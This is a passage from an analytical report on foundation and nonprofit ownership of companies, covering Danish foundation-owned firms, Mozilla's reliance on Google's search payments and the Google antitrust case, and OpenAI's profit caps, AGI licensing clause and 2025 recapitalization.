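The comparison has weaknesses. Foreign buyers often take over profitable Danish companies that have no foundation to protect them, which removes strong competitors from the sample. Foundation-owned companies may also look profitable because they are short of capital and can pursue only their best projects. A study of the American chocolate maker Hershey, which a school's trust controls, concluded that foundation control was inefficient. Hansmann and Thomsen object that the study relied on share prices around a single event, and that Hershey outperformed its industry over the surrounding four years.

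A few researchers have measured outcomes other than profit. Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, found that German foundation-owned companies used more labour than similar companies. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a 28-country study in which foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. These ratings come closer to measuring a mission than profits do, but they cover so many policies and practices that a company could score well and still release a dangerous product. None of these studies tested whether a foundation made its company give up revenue to prevent harm from its technology.

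#### Founders donate successful companies

Founders rarely leave a failing company to a foundation. Thomsen and colleagues also point out that a typical founder might make the gift about 30 years after starting the company, so companies that fail early never become foundation-owned. They therefore compared only companies that had reached age 30. By age 60, about 30% of the foundation-owned companies had disappeared, compared with 80% of the others. This comparison excludes early failures, but founders may still have chosen foundations for companies that were already unusually strong or cautious. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of foundation ownership from the effect of that choice.

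Danish savings banks are a useful comparison because no founder selected them for foundation control. A 1988 law let these cooperatives become companies controlled by foundations. Hansmann and Thomsen report that 17 converted and only 6 survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations' directors. The group is small, and the industry was in crisis everywhere. Still, these banks are the closest this research comes to testing whether foundations restrain dangerous conduct, and the results were poor.

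*Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) added that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped to fund the research. These funders had an interest in a favourable account of their own form of ownership, though that does not make the findings wrong.

### Distance between the two boards

Some foundations have the same board members as their companies and no office or staff of their own. Others have their own directors and premises and deal with the company much as an outside owner would. In an earlier version of their paper, Hansmann and Thomsen called this separation "managerial distance."

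Hansmann and Thomsen scored 110 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 on an index from 0 to 5. A company gained a point if no more than two people sat on both boards, if outsiders owned some of its shares, if the foundation had a separate address, if the foundation owned more than one company, or if the foundation's charter had a general charitable purpose. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average return of 5%. Companies with no more than two shared directors earned 6.4%, and those with more earned 3.8%. Returns were highest when a few of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that this keeps the foundation informed without making its directors judge their own work.

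The direction of cause is uncertain, since a profitable company can more easily afford separate offices and attract outside shareholders. To check this, the researchers scored 84 of the companies as they had been in 1998. The 1998 scores predicted profits in 2003 to 2008, while 1998 profits did not predict later scores, which supports the researchers' explanation. The relationship was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at changes within each company over time, but this was a weak test because few companies changed their structure during the study.

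Hansmann and Thomsen think distance from the company leads a foundation's directors to see themselves as owners and to judge the company by its results. This could help or hurt a safety mission. Directors who do not also run the company may find it easier to overrule its managers, but the study found only an association between such directors and higher profits. The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and its company overlap heavily, so they would earn no point for separation on the study's measure of distance.

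A Danish state authority supervises foundation boards but rarely intervenes. It checks that foundations obey their charters and the law, and cannot overrule business decisions. It can replace directors only for gross violations, and Hansmann and Thomsen knew of just one recent case. Private parties generally cannot sue over mismanagement. If a charter contained a clear safety duty, the authority could in principle enforce it.

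### Companies that need other people's money

Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership does not suit every company. It works best for companies that already have substantial equity and can fund much of their growth from earnings. The foundation-owned companies in their study averaged 817 employees, and few resembled a company that must raise tens of billions of dollars to stay competitive.

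Eldar and Ørberg expect investors to have informal influence over a company that needs their money, and shares with extra votes do not prevent this. Novo Nordisk did not need its shareholders' money when the foundation replaced its board in 2025. It paid them dividends of DKK 11.70 a share for the year, or roughly DKK 52 billion in total. Investors who disliked the new chair could only sell their shares to somebody else. The Danish findings are therefore good evidence that a foundation can keep its votes for generations, but weak evidence that it could use them against investors its company depends on.

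### Why the form is rare in the United States

American foundations once owned many companies. By the 1960s, members of Congress suspected that rich families were using foundations to avoid tax while keeping control of their businesses, and that the foundations passed little of the profit to charity. Howard Hughes's medical institute was an extreme example. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 limited the business holdings of private foundations, charities that usually get their money from one family or company.

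Under the act, a private foundation and its insiders, such as major donors and their families, may together hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people effectively control the company. A foundation that receives a larger stake as a gift normally has five years to reduce it. After that, it owes a tax of 10% of the value of the excess, and a further 200% if it still does not sell. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could not keep its 77% of the votes under these rules.

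In 2018 Congress created an exception, largely for Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman had left to his foundation. The foundation must own all the voting stock and must not have bought any of its stake. The company must pass all its net operating income to the foundation, apart from reasonable reserves, and the donor's family cannot run it. The exception works for a company like Newman's Own that gives its profits away, but not for one that needs outside investors, because they could receive neither votes nor a share of the profits.

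The limits do not generally apply to public charities, which include schools, hospitals, medical research organisations and charities with broad public support, so a school's trust can still control Hershey. Patagonia's Holdfast Collective avoids the limits because it is a social welfare organisation, and its donors get no tax deduction for their gifts.

A charity that qualifies as a public charity through broad public support can lose that status if its company pays it too much in dividends. It must usually get at least a third of its support from the public, and dividends count towards its total support but not its public support. If its company pays it $100 million in dividends and it has no other income, it needs about $50 million in qualifying public support to pass. Under an alternative test, it can qualify with as little as 10% if it can show that it actively seeks public support.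 The Mozilla Foundation, which owns the maker of the Firefox browser, is a public charity and can therefore own the whole company.

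## Mozilla's dependence on payments from Google

Mozilla's Firefox browser descends from Netscape, an early browser whose makers published its code in 1998 as they lost users to Microsoft. The developers who carried on the work set up the Mozilla Foundation in 2003. Two years later, the foundation moved Firefox into a wholly owned taxable subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation. The foundation has sole control of the corporation and is entitled to all its profits. No outside shareholder can demand dividends or force a sale, and employees hold no stock that would let them profit from one.

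The Mozilla Foundation's mission is to keep the internet open and accessible to everyone, and its published principles treat privacy and security as fundamental. Protecting people's privacy can require a company to turn down money, although Mozilla's mission is not a safety mission in the sense of preventing harm from AI. The pressure on Mozilla to compromise comes from Google, its largest customer.

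### How a default-search payment works

When someone types "car insurance" into Firefox's address bar without having chosen a search engine, Firefox sends the query to Google, the default in most countries, and Google shows ads beside the results. To use invented numbers, if the user clicks on an ad for which an insurer pays $10, and Mozilla's contract gives it 40%, Mozilla receives $4. Mozilla therefore earns more when people use Firefox, keep the default engine and click on ads, and earns nothing from Google when they switch to another engine or block the ads.

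Mozilla was a very small charity until these payments increased its revenue. Baker (2007), who then led Mozilla, put the combined revenue of the foundation and the company at $2.4 million in 2003 and $52.9 million in 2005. Google also became a competitor in 2008, when it launched its own browser, Chrome. The Register (2008) reported that Google had renewed its contract with Mozilla for three years just before the launch.

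The table draws mainly on the Mozilla Foundation's audited accounts from 2005 to 2023. Nearly all the royalties come from search engines, mostly Google.

| Year | Total revenue | Royalties | Royalties as a share of revenue | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $53 million | $51 million | 95% | $30 million |
| 2006 | $67 million | $62 million | 92% | $58 million |
| 2014 | $330 million | $323 million | 98% | $267 million |
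| 2022 | $594 million | $510 million | 86% | $1.20 billion |
| 2023 | $653 million | $495 million | 76% | $1.34 billion |

The drop to 76% in 2023 came mostly from investment returns, so it is little sign of progress towards independence. Revenue from subscriptions and advertising, which Mozilla hopes will replace search income, fell from $75.7 million in 2022 to $64.8 million in 2023, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Mozilla blamed the fall in royalties mainly on distribution deals that were not renewed.

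Mozilla's net assets would cover about two and a half years of spending at the 2023 rate, if it could turn all of them into cash. That is a large reserve for a charity, and it would give Mozilla time to look for other income. But the reserve is too small to replace Google's payments the way HHMI's endowment replaced Hughes Aircraft. Spending 4% of it each year would provide about $53 million, roughly a tenth of what Mozilla spends now.

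#### The tax dispute over search income

The search payments also put the foundation's legal status in question. In 2004, before the company existed, the foundation paid no tax on the $4.4 million it received from search, which was 76% of its revenue. The IRS opened an audit in 2008. Tom's Hardware's *Mozilla Settles With IRS and pays $1.5 Million* explains that the foundation had declared its income from Google as royalties and left it out of the public support test for public charities.

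The possible tax bill was manageable, and the Mozilla Foundation had set money aside for it. Losing public charity status could have been much worse, because the limits on private foundations' business holdings might have forced the foundation to sell most of the company that makes Firefox. Baker (2012) announced that the foundation had settled for $1.5 million, which released $15 million it had held in reserve. The foundation still owns the whole company, which pays tax on its search income.

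### The Yahoo contract

In November 2014 Mozilla agreed to replace Google with Yahoo as Firefox's default search engine in the United States, starting that December. Fortune's *Yahoo to replace Google as default U.S. Firefox search engine* (2014) reported that the contract would last five years. Yahoo also agreed to honour Do Not Track requests from Firefox users, which ask websites not to track them, although it had stopped honouring such requests from everyone else. This privacy condition was much like the safety conditions in patent licences.

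Mozilla later said it had switched to Yahoo to support competition in search. But Yahoo had also promised about $375 million a year for American searches alone, more than Mozilla's worldwide royalties in 2014. The contract is therefore weak evidence that Mozilla would give up income for an open web.

Mozilla had also negotiated an unusual right to leave the contract and still collect the annual payments if another company bought Yahoo and Mozilla found the buyer unacceptable. *A Company You Don't Expect Could Make $1 Billion* (Reisinger, 2016) described how much this clause might be worth if Yahoo were sold. Verizon bought Yahoo's main business in June 2017, and in November Mozilla ended the contract and went back to Google. Mozilla and Yahoo sued each other and then settled. Mozilla recorded about $338 million from the settlement in 2019, a substantial part of its current reserve.

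The clause gave Mozilla power over a much larger partner, but it protected Mozilla's income rather than its users' privacy. Google does not honour Do Not Track, so users lost that protection when Mozilla returned to Google. Mozilla also had reasons besides money for going back. Many users had disliked Yahoo's results, and some had changed the search engine themselves or stopped using Firefox.

### Privacy decisions that cost or earned money

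Mozilla's best-known privacy decision was to block trackers by default. Advertising companies use small files called cookies to recognise the same person on many websites. In 2013 Mozilla planned to block most cookies from sites other than the one a person was visiting. Advertisers protested, and Mozilla postponed the plan, explaining that a simple block would stop some harmless cookies and miss some trackers. It began blocking known trackers for all users in September 2019. Mozilla argued that people did not expect hundreds of companies to follow them around the web, and that tracking slowed page loading.

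Mozilla's 2019 decision to block tracking cookies by default deprived advertising companies of useful data, but it probably had little effect on Mozilla's income. Search ads depend mainly on what the user has just typed, so Google could still sell them and pay Mozilla a share. Apple's browser had also restricted such cookies for years. Firefox's continued support for powerful ad blockers such as uBlock Origin is a better test of whether Mozilla will risk income for its mission, because these blockers can remove the search ads that Mozilla depends on for money. Google has withdrawn support for uBlock Origin in Chrome. Mozilla presents its own policy as giving users a choice, although the policy also attracts people who are unhappy with Chrome.

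#### Buying an advertising company

In June 2024 Mozilla bought Anonym, a company founded by two former Meta executives. Anonym helps advertisers learn whether people who saw their advertisements later bought the product. It combines the advertiser's sales records with the advertising platform's records in a secure system, adds random noise, and reports only totals, so neither company receives the other's data about individuals. Mozilla said that advertising pays for much of the free web and will not disappear, so making it less intrusive is better than staying out of it.

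The purchase also served Mozilla's need for new income. In MediaPost's *Google DOJ Trial*, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, described a larger advertising network in Firefox as part of the effort to diversify revenue. These aims can coexist, but a company that sells advertising has less incentive to block it.

A month after the purchase, Mozilla switched on a system in Firefox that measured whether advertisements worked, without asking users. Mozilla had developed the technique with Meta. It said this was a limited test, that the system revealed only totals, and that consent pop-ups were a poor way to protect people. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint, and Mozilla later dropped the system. Foundation ownership did not prevent the launch, and no one inside Mozilla is known to have had the power to veto it.

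#### The 2025 terms of use

In February 2025 Mozilla published terms of use for Firefox that gave it a broad licence to use information people entered in the browser. It also removed its website's statement that it had never sold users' personal data and never would. Many users concluded that Mozilla was preparing to sell their browsing histories.

Mozilla replied that it needed the licence to make the browser work, for example to send what a user typed to the site they wanted. Within days it rewrote the licence to limit it to such purposes and state that Mozilla gained no ownership of the content, but it did not restore the old promise. Some state laws, including California's, define a sale of data very broadly, and Mozilla said it shared some data with advertising partners to keep Firefox commercially viable. It said it removed identifying details from this data or shared it only in aggregate.

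The legal explanation is plausible, and there is no evidence that Mozilla began selling browsing histories. But any user could understand the old promise, and Mozilla could withdraw it without anyone's consent. Withdrawing it would have been harder if the foundation had put it in a contract with an outside privacy group that could sue to enforce it.

#### Layoffs at the foundation

The company had already cut about 60 jobs in early 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. That November the foundation laid off about 30% of its own staff and closed its advocacy and global programmes divisions, according to the Longterm Wiki. Mozilla said it was reorganising to work faster and with more focus, and that its other teams would continue advocacy work.

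A shortage of money explains the cuts only partly, at best. Mozilla described the foundation's financial outlook as strong in its report on 2023, and the group had more than $1.3 billion in net assets. But the foundation's own programmes ran on much less. In 2023 it received $7.8 million in donations and grants and $18.6 million in royalties from the Mozilla companies, mostly for the use of its brands. Nothing suggests that Google asked for the cuts, but they reduced the part of Mozilla whose work depended least on selling a product. The foundation fully owned a company with about $500 million in search income, but this did not guarantee a budget for that work.

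### The antitrust case against Google

In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying browser and phone makers to make its search engine the default. The US Justice Department wanted him to ban nearly all such payments. A ban would have disrupted the contracts that supported Google's monopoly, but it would also have reduced the income of the Mozilla Foundation, a charity that campaigns for an open web.

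Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's finance chief, testified on 2 May 2025 that Google provided about 85% of Mozilla's annual revenue of $570 million (Vasant and May, 2025, *Google expert says US DOJ remedies in search trial*). He called this dependence undesirable, but said no other search company could pay as much. Losing the money would force Mozilla to cut spending on Firefox. More users would then leave, which would reduce income further and might eventually put Firefox out of business.

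Mozilla based its estimate of the damage on a 2021 experiment in which it quietly moved some Firefox users from Google to Microsoft's Bing for a year. A government lawyer objected that the test covered only desktop computers, not phones. Muhlheim answered that the real loss would probably be larger, because Microsoft could cut the share of revenue it paid once Google was no longer bidding. Mozilla had an obvious interest in a high estimate, and its reserve makes a sudden collapse unlikely, though a slow decline is more plausible.

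Mehta took that risk seriously. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued in September, he refused to ban the payments. He reasoned that many browser makers would keep Google as the default without payment because their users preferred it, so Google would receive much the same searches and save billions of dollars. He barred exclusive contracts and payments conditional on Google keeping its default position for more than one year. He also said he might reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

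The one-year limit could make Mozilla's income less secure, since its earlier contracts lasted several years. Mozilla had already extended its existing contract with Google to 1 December 2026.

#### The appeals

Both sides appealed. Google is contesting the finding that it broke the law. Mulholland (2026) defended Google in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, citing testimony that Mozilla featured Google because it gave users the best search. The government is again asking for a payment ban. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed on 21 October, the US Department of Justice argues that Mehta never decided whether a ban was necessary to restore competition and gave other considerations too much weight. The appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument.

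Mozilla entered the appeal in August 2026. It warned that without Google's payments it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). A browser engine is the software that turns a website's code into the page users see. Mozilla's engine, Gecko, is the only major one that does not belong to Google or Apple. If it disappeared, website developers would have less reason to follow common standards and could design only for those two companies' engines.

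MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026) summarises Mozilla's brief as a defence of Mehta's remedies, which also require Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Mozilla therefore does not side with Google on everything, but the two companies want the same result on the payments, which matter most to Mozilla. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which supports stronger competition law, urged the court to prohibit payments for default placement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposed a compromise in which Google could pay for default placement on no more than half the devices in each of a partner's product lines. The partner would keep some income, and Google's rivals could compete for placement on the remaining devices.

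Mozilla's argument has merit, because a remedy that strengthened competition in search but destroyed an independent browser would do the open web more harm than good. The case also shows how dependence on a company's money can put a nonprofit's budget in conflict with its mission. Mehta asked Muhlheim whether Mozilla would be better off with a second search company as good as Google, and he agreed that it would. But he said such a company would need time and investment to develop, and Mozilla could not wait that long without Google's money. Mozilla therefore relies on payments that, in Mehta's own account, help to keep Google's rivals weak, even though a stronger rival would be in its long-term interest.

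### New partners and a small market share

Mozilla has been adding partners. On 18 August 2026, it made Startpage, a search engine that does not store users' queries, a built-in option for desktop Firefox users in Germany, France, Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Firefox users were already making more than a billion Startpage searches a year through add-ons and manual settings (Rijo, 2026, *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries*). Startpage is an option in a menu, so users who don't change their settings keep the existing default.

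A month later Mozilla (2026) announced a partnership with the French AI company Mistral. Mozilla added one of Mistral's models to those from other companies in Smart Window, a test version of Firefox with a built-in AI assistant. Mozilla said it wanted to keep a few large companies from controlling the browser, the search engine and the AI model together. The deals fit its mission of giving people a choice, but Mozilla mentioned no payment to itself in the Mistral announcement. There is no sign yet that either partner could replace a meaningful part of Google's payments.

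Mozilla's bargaining power depends on how many people use Firefox. *Firefox has an ambitious new roadmap* (TechSpot, 2026) cites figures from the measurement firm StatCounter that put Firefox's share of desktop browsing at 5.88% in May 2025 and 3.79% in May 2026. *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam* (Cubbins, 2026) gives 5.64% for November 2026, up from 4.26% a year earlier. Swings of that size within months suggest the measurements are unreliable, so it is hard to say whether Firefox is recovering. All of these figures are far below the roughly 30% share Firefox held around 2010.

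### What full ownership protected

The clearest benefit of foundation ownership is probably that Mozilla kept developing Gecko, Firefox's browser engine. In 2018, Microsoft announced that it would give up its own engine and rebuild its browser on Google's freely available code. An owner interested only in profit might well have done the same with Firefox, since an engine is expensive to develop and most users never notice which one they have. Mozilla had no investors who could force it to stop paying for Gecko, and it continued to do so, although in 2020 it laid off about 250 people, including the team working on an experimental successor.

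Owning Firefox could not fund the development of its browser engine. Mozilla depends on payments from a customer, Google, much as some AI companies depend on outside capital, so Google can influence Mozilla's decisions without a vote on its board. Although the foundation can refuse to sell Firefox, it cannot make another search company match Google's bid for Firefox's users.

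## OpenAI's profit cap and its exclusion of AGI from investors' rights

Mozilla never had to sell shares because a customer's payments covered its costs, but OpenAI needed outside investors. To limit what they could take, OpenAI capped each investor's total return, with any further profit going to the nonprofit. It also excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the technology it licensed to Microsoft, its largest backer. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The caps ended in October 2025, and most of what remained of the AGI exclusion ended in April 2026.

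### Why the charity formed a company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They expected donations to pay for the research, and Musk gave about $38 million. By 2017 they doubted that donations would be enough, because better AI models needed far more computing power. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, GPT-3 (2020) took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 (2018). OpenAI also had to compete for engineers with companies that could pay them in shares.

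Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, while the other founders leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. Musk later sued over the change, and CBS News reports that a jury rejected the suit as too late. A January 2026 court order in the case, reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, quotes private notes from 2017 in which Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". OpenAI needed capital, but at least one of the people who designed the new structure also hoped to get rich from it.

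A charity cannot sell shares in itself, so in March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. In return, the nonprofit received a capped stake, which OpenAI says matched an independent valuation of the assets, and the right to all profits above everyone's caps, and these claims on the subsidiary became its main asset.

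OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company and predicted that success would create far more value than the company would owe its investors and staff. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. OpenAI warned that it might change the arrangement "as the world changes".

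### The order of payment

The company did not have to pay anything out and could spend all its cash on research. If it did pay out, investors and employees came first, each up to the limit in their own contract. The first investors, including Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could receive up to 100 times their investment. Everything above the limits belonged to the nonprofit.

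TechCrunch pointed out in 2019 that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. An OpenAI representative later testified that the cap for the whole company was "north of $250 billion", and that the company had to pay out that amount before the nonprofit received any of the excess.

Suppose the capped claims totaled exactly $250 billion and the company paid them all at the same rate. The investor's $1 billion claim would be 0.4% of the total. If the company paid out $50 billion, the investor would receive $200 million and there would be no excess for the nonprofit. If it paid out $250 billion, the investor would receive the full $1 billion, and there would still be no excess. If it paid out $1 trillion, the investor would still receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $750 billion. In an ordinary company, an investor with 0.4% of the shares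 would have received $4 billion of that $1 trillion.

The actual schedule was less even. Fortune (2023) reported that under the 2023 deal, Microsoft would take nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it reached its own cap.

The cap did little to reduce the commercial pressure on OpenAI in its early years. An investor that has received five times its money under a 100-times cap still gains from every additional dollar of profit. The cap was mainly a rule for sharing profits if OpenAI became enormously successful. The company never paid out enough to reach the limits, so the nonprofit never received any excess profit.

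### Lower caps that grew each year

OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. The court order shows how Microsoft's terms changed.

| Date of investment | Amount | Most that Microsoft could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
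| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The falling multiples favoured the nonprofit, because each new dollar of investment put a smaller claim ahead of the nonprofit's. The 20% annual increase worked against it, since the $60 billion limit would reach $124 billion after four increases and $924 billion after fifteen. A growing limit gives investors less reason to demand quick payment, which could help a company that wants to be cautious, but the nonprofit may wait indefinitely for its share unless profits grow very quickly.

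OpenAI never published a full list of the caps, their current total or the size of the nonprofit's own capped stake. The court order appeared almost three months after the recapitalization removed the caps, so most people who argued about the terms in 2025 could not calculate what the nonprofit was giving up.

### Microsoft's licence and the AGI clause

Microsoft's 2019 investment also gave it commercial rights to OpenAI's work. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft would become the preferred partner for selling any OpenAI technology short of AGI. Brockman said at the time that OpenAI could refuse to license even pre-AGI technology if that would go against its mission. Microsoft's rights grew with each investment but continued to exclude AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

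The exclusion worked much like the Broad Institute's limits on what companies may do with CRISPR. If the board had decided that a new model was AGI, Microsoft could have kept selling OpenAI's earlier models but would have had no right to the new one. The board could have sold the new model, restricted it to research or kept it off the market without breaking OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that OpenAI had explicitly reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern.

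Declaring AGI would have been very expensive for OpenAI because the board would have cut off Microsoft, which supplied the company's computers and much of its capital. Microsoft could also have disputed the decision because the definition of AGI was so vague. The two companies later tied the definition to money, reportedly describing AGI as a system that could generate about $100 billion in profit (Willison, 2026). Under that test, a very capable and dangerous system might not have counted as AGI until it could make that much money.

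#### The 2025 and 2026 amendments

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and would now include AGI. According to Lockwood, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods, the confidential techniques OpenAI uses to develop its models, until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

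In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced a new agreement under which Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but OpenAI can license the same technology to others and sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the share as 20%. GeekWire cites a report that the total is $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion in revenue.

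Willison concludes that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the research methods, so the expert panel may still have a small role regarding them.

In April, Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, and OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by reaching AGI. The agreement may well have been good business for both, but neither had a commercial reason to restore the original exclusion, which protected the nonprofit's freedom to decide what to do with AGI. The board is not known to have ever used the exclusion to keep a model from Microsoft. To hold back a dangerous model, the nonprofit now has to rely mainly on its safety committee's power to stop a release, one of the conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware set in 2025.

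### From a $30 billion stake to 26%

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run the business outside the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers and advocates who had opposed the plan, cites January 2025 reports that the nonprofit would get a stake worth about $30 billion. That was 19% of the company's latest valuation, or 9% of the valuation it was then negotiating with investors.

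In May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It still planned to remove the profit caps. Altman wrote that they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". In September, OpenAI said the nonprofit's stake would be worth $100 billion.

The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. All of them own ordinary stock with no cap on its value. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to technical work on making society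 more resilient to AI, but gave no dates for spending it.

The foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares in the future on fixed terms. It pays only if the share price has risen more than tenfold when the warrant expires after 15 years, and it pays more the higher the price is above that level. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires average growth of nearly 17% a year. OpenAI has not published the number of shares involved. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, cites a report in The Information that the foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company's value reached $5 trillion.

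### Comparing the two deals

Let V be everything the company ever pays to its owners, and let C be the total of all capped claims. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would receive V − C, or nothing if V is less than C. Under the new terms, it receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, which gives V = C/0.74, or about 1.35C. The nonprofit would have done better under the old terms only if the company pays out more than that.

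Nobody outside OpenAI knows C. The table compares the results when C is $250 billion, the minimum OpenAI's representative gave, and when it is $1 trillion. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Total payout (V) | Old terms, C = 250 | Old terms, C = 1,000 | New terms (26%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| 500 | 250 | 0 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 0 | 260 |
| 2,000 | 1,750 | 1,000 | 520 |
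| 5,000 | 4,750 | 4,000 | 1,300 |

The two deals pay the same amount when the total payout is about $338 billion if C is $250 billion, or about $1.35 trillion if C is $1 trillion.

The formula leaves out the warrant, which makes the new terms better for the nonprofit if the company is extremely successful. It also leaves out the nonprofit's own capped stake under the old terms, which was about 2% of the company according to a 2023 report. The nonprofit's 26% stake will shrink as the company sells new shares, although new investors would also have increased C under the old terms.

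In October 2025 the value of the nonprofit's stake implied that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. If the company were certain to pay its owners exactly that much, the new terms would be better for the nonprofit only if C was above $370 billion. But the company's future is very uncertain, and uncertainty makes the old terms more valuable to the nonprofit. Suppose C is $370 billion, and the company has an even chance of paying out nothing or $1 trillion, which still averages $500 billion. Under the new terms the nonprofit would receive $130 billion on average. Under the old terms it would have an even chance of receiving nothing or $630 billion, which averages $315 billion.

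The annual increases in the caps could reverse this result. If the whole $250 billion grew by 20% a year, as Microsoft's largest cap did, and the company paid none of it in the meantime, C would reach almost $3.9 trillion after fifteen increases. With a payout of $5 trillion, the nonprofit would then get about $1.1 trillion under the old terms, less than the $1.3 trillion it would get from its 26% stake, even without the warrant. The court order documents the 20% increase only for Microsoft's 2023 investment, so whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends heavily on contracts that OpenAI has not published.

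### OpenAI's case for removing the caps

OpenAI argued that it could not raise enough money under the old structure. In its letter to California's attorney general, it said that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because it could not offer them ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. According to Obsolete, OpenAI might have had to repay $26.6 billion. OpenAI also noted in the letter that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and that Google had committed $75 billion. It argued that if it fell behind such companies, organisations with no charitable mission would control AGI.

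The conditions that investors set are good evidence that they disliked the caps, but weaker evidence that OpenAI could not have raised the money with caps in place, because investors had a financial reason to ask for their removal anyway. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that a limit of 100 times the original investment hardly affects a company's ability to raise funds. His argument is convincing for the first investors but less so for later ones, since Microsoft's 2023 limit started at six times its investment. OpenAI could have offered new investors higher caps, since it already negotiated each investor's cap separately.

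Altman's point about competition also has some merit, because an investor who can buy uncapped shares in a rival will pay less for capped ones. But if many companies share the market for AGI, no company is likely to make enough to reach its caps, so keeping the caps should cost investors little. Investors insisted on removing the caps, which suggests that they saw a real chance of reaching them.

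OpenAI's argument for simpler shares is stronger. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman had called a public offering the company's most likely path, and selling the public a mixture of claims with different limits would have been very difficult. However, the need for ordinary shares does not determine how many the nonprofit should receive, since OpenAI could have given it 40% or 60% of them.

### The case that the public lost

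Critics argue that the nonprofit gave up the most important part of its claim. When OpenAI created the caps, Brockman wrote that in the event of great success, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". Obsolete uses the economist Anton Korinek's models of the value of AGI to estimate that OpenAI could be worth $30.9 trillion. The nonprofit's 26% stake would then be worth about $8 trillion. Under the old terms, with capped claims of $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received almost $30 trillion. Such estimates are extremely speculative, but OpenAI adopted the caps for outcomes like this one.

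The caps had become expensive for Microsoft well before anything so extreme happened. Its three investments, totaling $13 billion, could have returned at most $92 billion, or about $104 billion if the first annual increase had already taken effect. Its new stake, which had no cap on further gains, was worth $135 billion on the day the recapitalization closed. That market value is not strictly comparable with the old limit, which applied to future payments.

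*Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, which the consumer group Public Citizen sent in September 2025, proposed that the nonprofit's compensation be at least the difference between the company's value without caps and its value with them. The company's estimated value had risen from $86 billion to $500 billion in less than two years, partly because investors expected the caps to disappear. If it would have been worth $300 billion with caps, the nonprofit should have received at least $200 billion. The principle is sensible, since the nonprofit was giving up the caps and their removal created the extra value. But nobody can observe what the company would have been worth with caps, and much of the rise came from its new products and rapid growth.

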